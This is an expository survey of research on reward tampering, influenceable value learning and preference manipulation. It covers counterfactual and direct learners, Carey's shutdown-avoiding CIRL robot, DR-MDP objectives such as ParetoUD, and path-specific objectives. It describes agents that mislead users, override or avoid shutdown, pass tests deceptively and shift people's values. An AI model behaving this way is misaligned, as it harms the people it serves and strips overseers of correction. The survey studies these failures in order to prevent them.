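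In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5, 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that takes this to mean she is nearly indifferent then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human has deliberately steered what the robot learns, and both benefit.

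Everitt and colleagues analyse the robot's side with a causal influence diagram. A direct learner's objective refers to the intended reward function itself, so at least in principle it has no implemented reward function to tamper with. It could still interfere with the data the user provides. But in the diagram, every path from those data to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, so the data can help the agent only by informing its choices. The agent's only instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended function.

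This conclusion requires the same three assumptions used for current-reward-function agents, applied to the user's data instead of the reward function. The privacy assumption is doubtful for a conversational assistant, because people often act on what they have just told somebody.

In the version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where a user can correct the reward function, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, it plans for the correction. If the grid also contained a feedback source the agent knew was unreliable, the agent would have no reason to go there because it would learn nothing from it.

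### Asking what the user would have said

The envelope that nobody tampered with corresponds to counterfactual learning. The designers choose a fixed policy $\pi$ that they consider safe, and the agent pursues the reward function that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

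The right-hand side depends on the environment and the fixed policy, but not on what the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues can therefore turn any learning process, however riggable, into an uninfluenceable one. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the fixed policy might be a safe one, such as walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has seen how the user makes corrections can work out that the user would then have installed the reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds without visiting the user.

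The quality of the result depends on the safe policy. A policy that barely influences the user is likely to reveal what an unmanipulated user wants, but if the designers pick one that misleads the user, the agent will pursue the misled user's goal. The agent also has to predict events that never happen. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if the mechanisms behind the user's feedback are stable and work the same way in the actual and imagined worlds. This condition is more plausible for a user who corrects two numbers on a grid than for one whose opinions have developed over months of conversation with the agent.

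Counterfactual agents may also ignore people's corrections. If the user corrects the reward function in a situation that the safe policy would never have led to, the agent may disregard the correction because it is not part of what would have happened under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, which is that a process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance. If the process consists of asking a parent, for example, they have to define both "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can't manipulate.

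The same paper offers an algebraic fix that doesn't require imagining another history. It adds correction terms to the reward functions so that the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. The result is unriggable, but it can include mixtures such as $1.5\,R - 0.5\,R'$, which reward the agent for doing badly by the standard of $R'$, an incentive few designers would accept.

### The remaining incentive to seek information

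Both remedies leave the agent with an incentive to gather information. Designers usually want this, but the definition of an uninfluenceable process doesn't limit the methods the agent can use. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about the user's preferences. The interrogation makes the evidence more informative without changing what the user wants, so the theory doesn't rule it out. A TI-ignoring agent has no comparable incentive, so Everitt and colleagues consider the guarantee for direct and counterfactual learning somewhat weaker.

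*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a subtler case. "Assistance game" is a later name for the cooperative game between a human and a robot, and in this version neither player sees everything. A woman must choose one of two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is optimised for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the processor's brand. Both machines are the ordinary type. If the assistant shows her the true specifications, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. If it makes one machine look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers, which is the preference that matters when the assistant later schedules a job for her.

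The assistant's best response is to give her the false picture. It has exactly the same goal as she does, and all it gains from misleading her is knowledge of what she wants. This behaviour is harder to classify than the reward tampering cases, and perhaps harder to notice, because the false observations help the agent do its task rather than avoid it.

Emmons and colleagues proved that this interference is unnecessary if the human and the assistant can exchange messages freely, because the woman can then state her preference. It is also unnecessary if she plays optimally, but she might then have to pick a machine she likes less as a coded message about types of processor, which hardly anyone would do. Free communication is more realistic, though messages take time and the two sides may misunderstand each other. When an assistant has many decisions to make, asking about each one could be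 more of a burden than the help is worth.

### When the agent misreads the evidence

Direct learning also depends on the agent interpreting its evidence correctly. To learn the intended reward function $\Theta^R_*$, the agent needs a prior over possible functions and a likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of user data given each function. An agent can usually improve a model of the world by comparing its predictions with what happens. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't learn the likelihood this way because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to specify the likelihood. The designers might assume that the user acts more or less rationally to pursue the goal. That assumption fails for data the agent has tampered with, because a misled user's behaviour may no longer fit the user's real goal.

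*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a specification mistake can do in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Earlier theorems had suggested that a robot unsure of its goal will accept being switched off, because it treats the order as evidence that stopping is better. Carey accepts this for a correctly specified robot, then introduces a bug into the specification.

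In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot values the risky option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the human tells it. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her expected reward is negative whatever she does.

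Shutting the robot down is worth 0, but a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. It may treat the order to stop as excellent evidence about $\theta$, but stopping isn't best under its faulty formula for any value of $\theta$. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe option first and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

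The fix fails if the robot can avoid the button. Carey tries two patches. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a correct robot shut down, so it is useless. The second compensates the robot for the reward it loses by stopping, but this works only if avoiding the button reduces the robot's reward. If avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, the robot avoids it.

Everitt and colleagues cite Carey for the danger of a misspecified likelihood. Carey's worked cases concern the sign error, and he notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. His argument also applies to a misspecified likelihood, because any of these mistakes can make the agent confident about the wrong thing and lead it to dismiss a correction as uninformative. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement about whether this willingness to override people is desirable. It is useful when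 the person has made a mistake, but the agent can't always distinguish that case from one where its own model is wrong and overriding the person is dangerous.

Testing the model first may not help. One proposal has the robot follow orders for a while and take over only if its model predicts the orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot whose program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, so the robot's predictions look perfect, and it passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, because a last resort shouldn't depend on every other part of the program being right. He thinks it should be possible to build one into a system that learns values.

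A less obvious modelling error needs no bug at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the next block can go on top or at the side. The shape the person wants requires a block at the side. The other shape still needs one block in each place, so either would be a sensible next move. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. If its belief in the correct shape is $b$ and the person places a block at the side, its new belief is

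$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}.$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is less than one-third. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore finish the wrong shape whatever the person does next. Whether the person puts the block on top or at the side, the robot adds one in the other position. Assuming a more rational person doesn't raise the limit, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

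The solution is a better model of the person. Someone who wanted the other shape and knew the robot was watching would place the block on top, because that move makes their goal unambiguous. A robot that expects people to choose their moves this way can take a block at the side as a clear signal that the person wants the alternative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step, whatever the robot believed at the start. They tested it only on the block-building task, and real users may not signal their goals so clearly.

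Larger systems still depend on their model of the human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps people build structures in a Minecraft-based environment without knowing in advance what they want to build. People judged it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained with standard pretraining and fine-tuning, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. The paper argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward rather than on the human's feedback. It also warns that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could perform poorly with real users. Removing the incentive to deceive is therefore not enough, since an assistant can serve the wrong goal without trying to change it.

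As a fallback for such errors, Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. The agent can then prepare for updates to its goal without protecting the process that learns it. If that process starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function.

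## When the person's own preferences change

The remedies so far all aim at a correct goal that stays the same. A direct learner looks for the intended reward function, and a counterfactual agent looks for what an undisturbed user would have said. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should do when no such goal exists. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, and the assistant can't follow both.

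The assistant may also have helped to change Alice's mind. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She is then truly satisfied with an outcome that would once have horrified her.

### Rewards that depend on who is judging

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It adds a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states" to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about the person that affects how they evaluate what the system does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The world and the person change together, with probabilities

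$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The earlier model of reward-function tampering also had a parameter that changed over time, but there the intended function provided a standard for telling a correction from a corruption. A DR-MDP has no such standard.

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step, whatever state the person is in at that step. The DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

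In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two selves score the actions as follows:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

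A designer might score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 in the first step and 100 in each later step, once his preferences have changed. Over two steps this totals 0, less than the 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore change Bob's preferences.

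Bob's later enjoyment can outweigh his first objection, and so justify converting him, only if the numbers are right and the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale. Natural Bob could block the conversion by reporting a bigger loss, influenced Bob could respond by reporting a bigger gain, and nothing in the model would stop them from raising their numbers further.

A system that maximizes real-time reward can influence a person even when the original and influenced selves both prefer inaction. In another example, the original self gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences the person only because the influenced self gives higher scores to both options.

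### Holding on to the first preferences

The obvious alternative is to ignore later changes and score every step by the preferences the person started with:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. This initial-reward objective is the analogue of current-reward-function optimisation. A system that uses it leaves natural Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it shows him conspiracy theories forever. Should he return to his natural state by chance, the system would convert him again, although he would now object. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again at regular intervals may not help, because a Bob who is locked in will ask for more of the same.

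An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also cause the person to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step of it at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, however unhappy he becomes. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of his living as a poet.

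The TI-ignoring agent described earlier is slightly different, because it replans at every step using the reward function it has at the time. It would not try to convert a recovered Bob again, since it would now be serving natural Bob, but it would keep showing conspiracy theories to a converted Bob. It would encourage Derek while he was ambitious, leave him alone once he was an unhappy poet, and start encouraging him again if his ambition returned.

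### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts. The table shows what each recommends if Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts out ambitious, and the system plans at least three steps ahead (except under the myopic objective):

| Objective | Preferences that score the outcome | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
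| Final reward | Those held at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have held at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, but the system may not change how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
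| Myopic reward | Those held now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | All that he could hold, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The final-reward objective constrains the system least, because it ignores the preferences of the person's earlier selves. Converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, since the converted Bob looks back and scores it at 100. The system stops encouraging Derek at the last moment so that his ambition returns and he approves of having been a poet. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a response after it has affected them. Flattery and false authority can therefore earn higher ratings.

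Natural shifts reward avoids freezing a person's preferences, but it forgoes any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway. It also doesn't help Derek, whose ambition is natural. Constrained real-time reward prohibits any change in how preferences develop, including the changes people want from a teacher or a therapist. Privileged reward works well if the designers pick the right preferences, but picking them is the problem they started with. They could pick Derek's ambition and make him miserable.

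ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every reachable self thinks it at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among these policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. This can permit real influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob, any exposure to conspiracy theories makes his natural self worse off, so only inaction passes. A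 single objecting self is enough to stop the system from helping.

Of the seven objectives that don't depend on a choice by the designers, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone, and in these examples they do so by never acting.

### Looking further ahead, or less far

The myopic system that makes Derek a poet shows that a system with a short horizon can still have reasons to influence people. Lengthening the horizon has several effects, which can work against each other.

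A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence available. If it takes ten steps to manipulate someone, an agent trained on five-step episodes can't discover how. A longer horizon also leaves more time for influence to increase the total reward, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward in finite, deterministic settings where the person has two possible reward functions and can't switch back after the change. If the average reward per step can be higher after the influence than without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

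But a longer horizon can also discourage influence that lowers later reward. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because users click on it. Those users then become disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the reward later, so a recommender that plans further ahead is rewarded for showing them proper news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Longer horizons could also let a system discover how to make its users addicted, which takes longer than getting a click.

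There may be no safe direction in which to adjust the horizon. In one constructed case, influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7, falling by 1 each step, while inaction earns 1 per step. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived case, influence earns 1 per step, while inaction earns slightly less than 1 in the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is then optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

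It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time but rank each candidate by how long it expects the user to keep watching that session. If its predictions are accurate enough and engineers repeatedly retrain it on the results of its own recommendations, it converges on the policy a long-term planner would choose. MONA lost its protection for a similar reason when its approval signal came to depend on later outcomes.

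### Two definitions of an incentive to influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with inaction. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The instrumental control incentive, by contrast, depends on whether controlling the person's preferences would change the agent's utility. Either definition can be met without the other.

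Suppose a system earns reward only for behaving as randomly as possible. Bob's preferences don't affect its utility, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them. Its random behaviour would still expose Bob to some conspiracy theories and change him, so it has an incentive for reward influence. Carroll and colleagues deliberately count such side effects. Methods that hide the person's changing preferences from the agent assume that accidental influence is fairly harmless, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings.

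The two-step version of Bob's case, scored by real-time reward, shows the opposite disagreement. The best policy is to do nothing and earn 20, so there is no incentive for reward influence. But if Bob became a conspiracy theorist even though the system did nothing at the first step, the system could show him conspiracy theories at the second step and earn 110 in total. Controlling his state would therefore increase the total reward, so there is an instrumental control incentive. The system leaves him alone only because its one way of converting him would lose more reward than it gained.

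The comparison with inaction is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether people will end up different. But it requires a baseline, and a recommender has to recommend something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the baseline instead, a system that showed ordinary news would count as influencing its users.

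### The same numbers with a different story

These definitions don't determine whether an influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, Diana rates a nudge −100 and no nudge 10. When she is energised, she rates a nudge 100 and no nudge −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

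Diana's case has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Yet many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, although others would find that paternalistic. Any rule that takes only the mathematical model as input must treat the two cases alike, so if the right answers differ, it gets at least one of them wrong. A causal diagram contains less information than the model, so it can't distinguish the two cases either.

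One objection is that the model omits relevant variables. Conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy, so adding variables for Bob's beliefs and Diana's health would distinguish the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete model, but reply that designers will rarely include everything relevant. Even a complete diagram would show only that one influence works through false beliefs and the other through exercise. Somebody would still have to decide that the first route is unacceptable and the second is fine. Path-specific objectives, which count an action's effects only along chosen causal paths, require designers to make the same decision first. Once they have made it, a diagram can help them check whether a system has an incentive to use a forbidden route.

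Another possible solution is to look for a "true" reward function behind the changing ones. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one exists. Even if it does, finding it would require either a perfect account of human biases or feedback from a fully informed, impartial person, and neither is available.

Refusing to influence anyone is not enough. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether the person directed a change doesn't determine whether it is legitimate, because Alice directed her assistant both when she told it to refuse her later requests and when she took that instruction back.

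Chatbots can already shift people's values in a chosen direction. In the experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), conversations with a chatbot moved people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and the changes were still present 14 days later. The experiment does not show whether ordinary training encourages chatbots to do this.

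*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives coders rules for deciding whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values in a real conversation. A change counts as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result authentically represents their values. These rules are sensible for reading transcripts, but they give a lot of weight to how the user feels after the change. A thoroughly converted Bob might also feel that his new views were authentically his.

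Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable, so designers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. In their proposal, the system pursues an estimate of the person's well-being subject to five constraints. One caps how far and how fast preferences may move. If $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the system's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

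$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) < \delta_{\max}$$

at every step, with a further limit on the sum over all steps. The baseline $\pi_0$ need not be inaction. For an educational program, it could be what a human tutor would do.

This cap treats Bob and Diana alike if their preferences move equally far from the baseline. A second constraint requires the person to endorse the outcome at the end, which the converted Bob does. The epistemic integrity constraint is the most likely to distinguish the two cases. It forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, but it requires an outside standard of evidence and doesn't cover moral disagreements. The remaining constraints discourage conflict between a person's wants and deeper values, and keep options open when the system is unsure what the person wants. Kanwal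 and Tran's proposal is an untested sketch, and they say that the choice of constraints and baseline is normative.

### Learning from people who are still changing

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves more than Carroll and colleagues do, but it holds fixed something they leave open. It studies a repeated game in which the human's preference $\theta^{(t)}$ can differ in every round and only the human sees it, and it gives efficient learning algorithms for both players. In the long run, the pair's average reward is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

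The guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins, so preferences may change over time but not in response to the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would for a user whom the assistant influences. They also score each round by the preference held in that round, which is real-time reward. This is harmless in their setting because the assistant can't affect which preferences are used for scoring.

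Some apparent changes in preference are really a person finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning. It gives the example of someone who samples many film genres before settling on thrillers. A recommender that treated each early choice as a fixed preference would get this person's tastes wrong.

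How much an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices eventually vanishes, it can learn which option is best but not, in general, how the others compare. Someone who always picks thrillers might dislike everything else or might enjoy all genres equally. The observer can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes in a regular way, choosing an option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R)$, where $\hat R$ is the person's current estimate of its value and $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose the better options. For each inferior option, the observer can infer how much they value it from how often they pick it. Both results assume that the person has one true reward function and that the observer only watches, whereas a real recommender also chooses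 which films the person gets to sample.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, do let the assistant influence its user. In their simplest model, $V$ stands for the user's values, $M$ for the assistant's model of those values, and $E$ for the values that would suit current social conditions:

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M).$$

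The user adapts to society at rate $w$, the assistant updates its model of the user at rate $\lambda$, and the assistant pulls the user towards that model with strength $\alpha$. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", though they acknowledge it is really a kind of influence. The model is an average of the user's past values, so the assistant always pulls the user back towards them.

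If $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$, the user ends up trailing behind it by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v.$$

With the paper's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and $v = 0.002$), this lag is 0.08, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. But the gap between the user and the assistant's model is $v/\lambda$, or 0.02, however strong the influence is. A user who judges the assistant by how well it understands them would notice nothing wrong. In simulations of a sudden change in social conditions, a population with weak assistant influence recovered quickly. One with strong influence remained poorly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily, because the assistants still agreed with their users. Populations recovered faster when their assistants updated their models faster.

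This lock-in happens without any incentive, since the assistant in the model doesn't plan or maximise anything, so removing a path from its objective would change nothing. The model also leaves out the question of legitimacy by assuming that the user's values should be at $E$. Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting a social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but in their equations a user who resists a harmful new norm counts as badly adapted.

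## The argument that one causal analysis covers every case

Each failure described so far has its own remedies, but in all of them the designers make the agent's objective ignore some effects of its actions. An agent can judge its plans by its current reward function, ask for feedback on an action it isn't taking, or work out what an undisturbed user would have said. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this approach. The designers mark the parts of the world that the agent should not use as a means to an end, and the objective ignores anything the agent achieves through them. If this works in every case, reward tampering and manipulated value learning are one failure that affects different variables.

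### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of an MDP into two parts. Designers can specify a sensible reward for the robust part, $S_t$. The other part, $Z_t$, is delicate, meaning it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm by deliberate influence). A person's political beliefs might be an example of delicate state.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values, as with political beliefs, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. They may know what they want but be unable to enforce it, because once the agent has altered its reward function, that function no longer penalises the change. The law may forbid rewarding the agent for certain effects, such as moving the market price of an asset. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies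 the law without regard to its political consequences.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't protect it. In a small example from the paper, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way is slow, and a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. The agent can barge the person into the water:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
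| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The agent gets no reward for the fall itself, but its best policy is to barge and then take the short way for a reward of 10. A designer could fix this case by adding a penalty for barging, but the method is meant for states where nobody can write such a penalty.

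### Holding the delicate state at a default

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the effect of one variable on another along chosen causal paths only. Farquhar and colleagues use this as an objective. The designers pick a default action $\bar a$, and the agent scores each possible action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}.$$

This is the total reward that would result if the agent took action $a$ now and followed policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state took the values it would have had after $\bar a$. The test for an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of counterfactual. Since $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on $a$, the objective contains no path from the action through the delicate state, so it gives the agent no incentive to control that state.

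In the earlier table of posts and clicks, what the recommender shows under this objective depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is apolitical posts, the user counts as calm whatever the recommender shows, so it chooses apolitical posts, as it did when a separate model of the user predicted the clicks. If the default is political posts, the user counts as agitated, and political posts score 8 while apolitical posts score 6. The recommender then shows political posts and the user ends up agitated, although the objective contains no incentive to agitate anyone.

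Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a policy the designers trust, but this requires a good simulator. Without one, designers can use a rule of thumb for how the state usually changes, or hold it at its present value if they expect it to change little.

In the ice-cream example, the agent takes the long way because holding the person's position at its present value makes the short way worthless while the person stands there. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The researchers also tried an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. This agent averages 0.9 under a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, while a standard agent that barges deliberately scores −1. However, the objective would give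 the agent no reason to help the person out of the water, because a rescue would also affect the delicate state.

An agent with this objective ignores the delicate state as a means to its goal, but it does not try to avoid influencing the state or to keep it constant. This is safe only if the state is also stable, so that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The method therefore suits parts of the world that are protected against accidents but not against deliberate interference. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes users type out a command before deleting their files protects the files from accidents but not from an attacker.

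### Earlier remedies as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues reinterpret several existing remedies as ways of holding a delicate variable at a default. The table uses their interpretation for every row except input tampering, which they don't discuss:

| Failure | Delicate variable | Remedy | What the remedy holds it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-function tampering | The implemented reward function | Current-reward-function optimisation | Its present value |
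| Feedback tampering | The mechanism that produces the feedback | Decoupled approval | Its value after a separately drawn action |
| Rigged value learning | The reward function that the process will arrive at | Counterfactual learning | Its value under a fixed safe policy |
| Manipulated preferences | The user's preferences | A preference model trained in advance and frozen | The preferences in the model |
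| Input tampering | The relationship between the world and the observations | Belief-based rewards | No default; they hold the agent's predictive model at its present version instead |

The causal analysis fits input tampering less well because a robot changes the relationship between the world and its camera image whenever it turns its head. An objective that held the whole relationship at a default would give the robot no credit for anything it saw after turning. Designers would have to separate proper changes from improper ones before they could cut the causal path.

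The framework also shows that some of the remedies rely on the privacy assumption described earlier. Work on reward tampering often assumes that the reward function cannot directly influence the rest of the world. In the general diagram, the assumption means there is no arrow from $Z_t$ to $S_{t+1}$. A user's preferences clearly violate it, since they affect what the user does next.

### A recommender experiment from 2022

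Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built. Small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked became more loyal and returned more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Each network learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best networks replaced the worst. This selection step rewards long-term influence, because a network scores better if its earlier recommendations have made its users more predictable.

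The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't shape people's tastes. They changed the score used for selection to measure how well each network would have done if preferences had followed a default. They tried all three kinds of default and averaged the results over 100 runs. Each version reduced drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary selection, without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty developed. The default based on a simulated policy did slightly better than the other two.

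Preferences still drifted, however. Even random recommendations changed them, because users in this simulation grow to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their tastes faster whether or not it has an incentive to. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, slowed learning at first, and preferences drifted less, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

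The simulation shows that the objective can remove one cause of drift in a trained system. It is weak evidence about real users, because its designers wrote the rule for how users' tastes change.

### The argument in four steps

Farquhar and colleagues claim to unify earlier methods, not to solve every case, and they present stability as a serious requirement. Their framework nevertheless supports a bolder argument that the failures in the table are really one:

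1. In each failure, the agent gains reward by influencing a variable that the designers wanted it to leave alone, so each failure is a causal path through such a variable.
2. A trained agent exploits a delicate variable only if its objective contains such a path.
3. Cutting the path out of the objective removes the incentive.
4. One analysis, which looks for the path, and one recipe, which holds the variable at a default, therefore suffice for every case.

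### Whether the path is a fact about the agent

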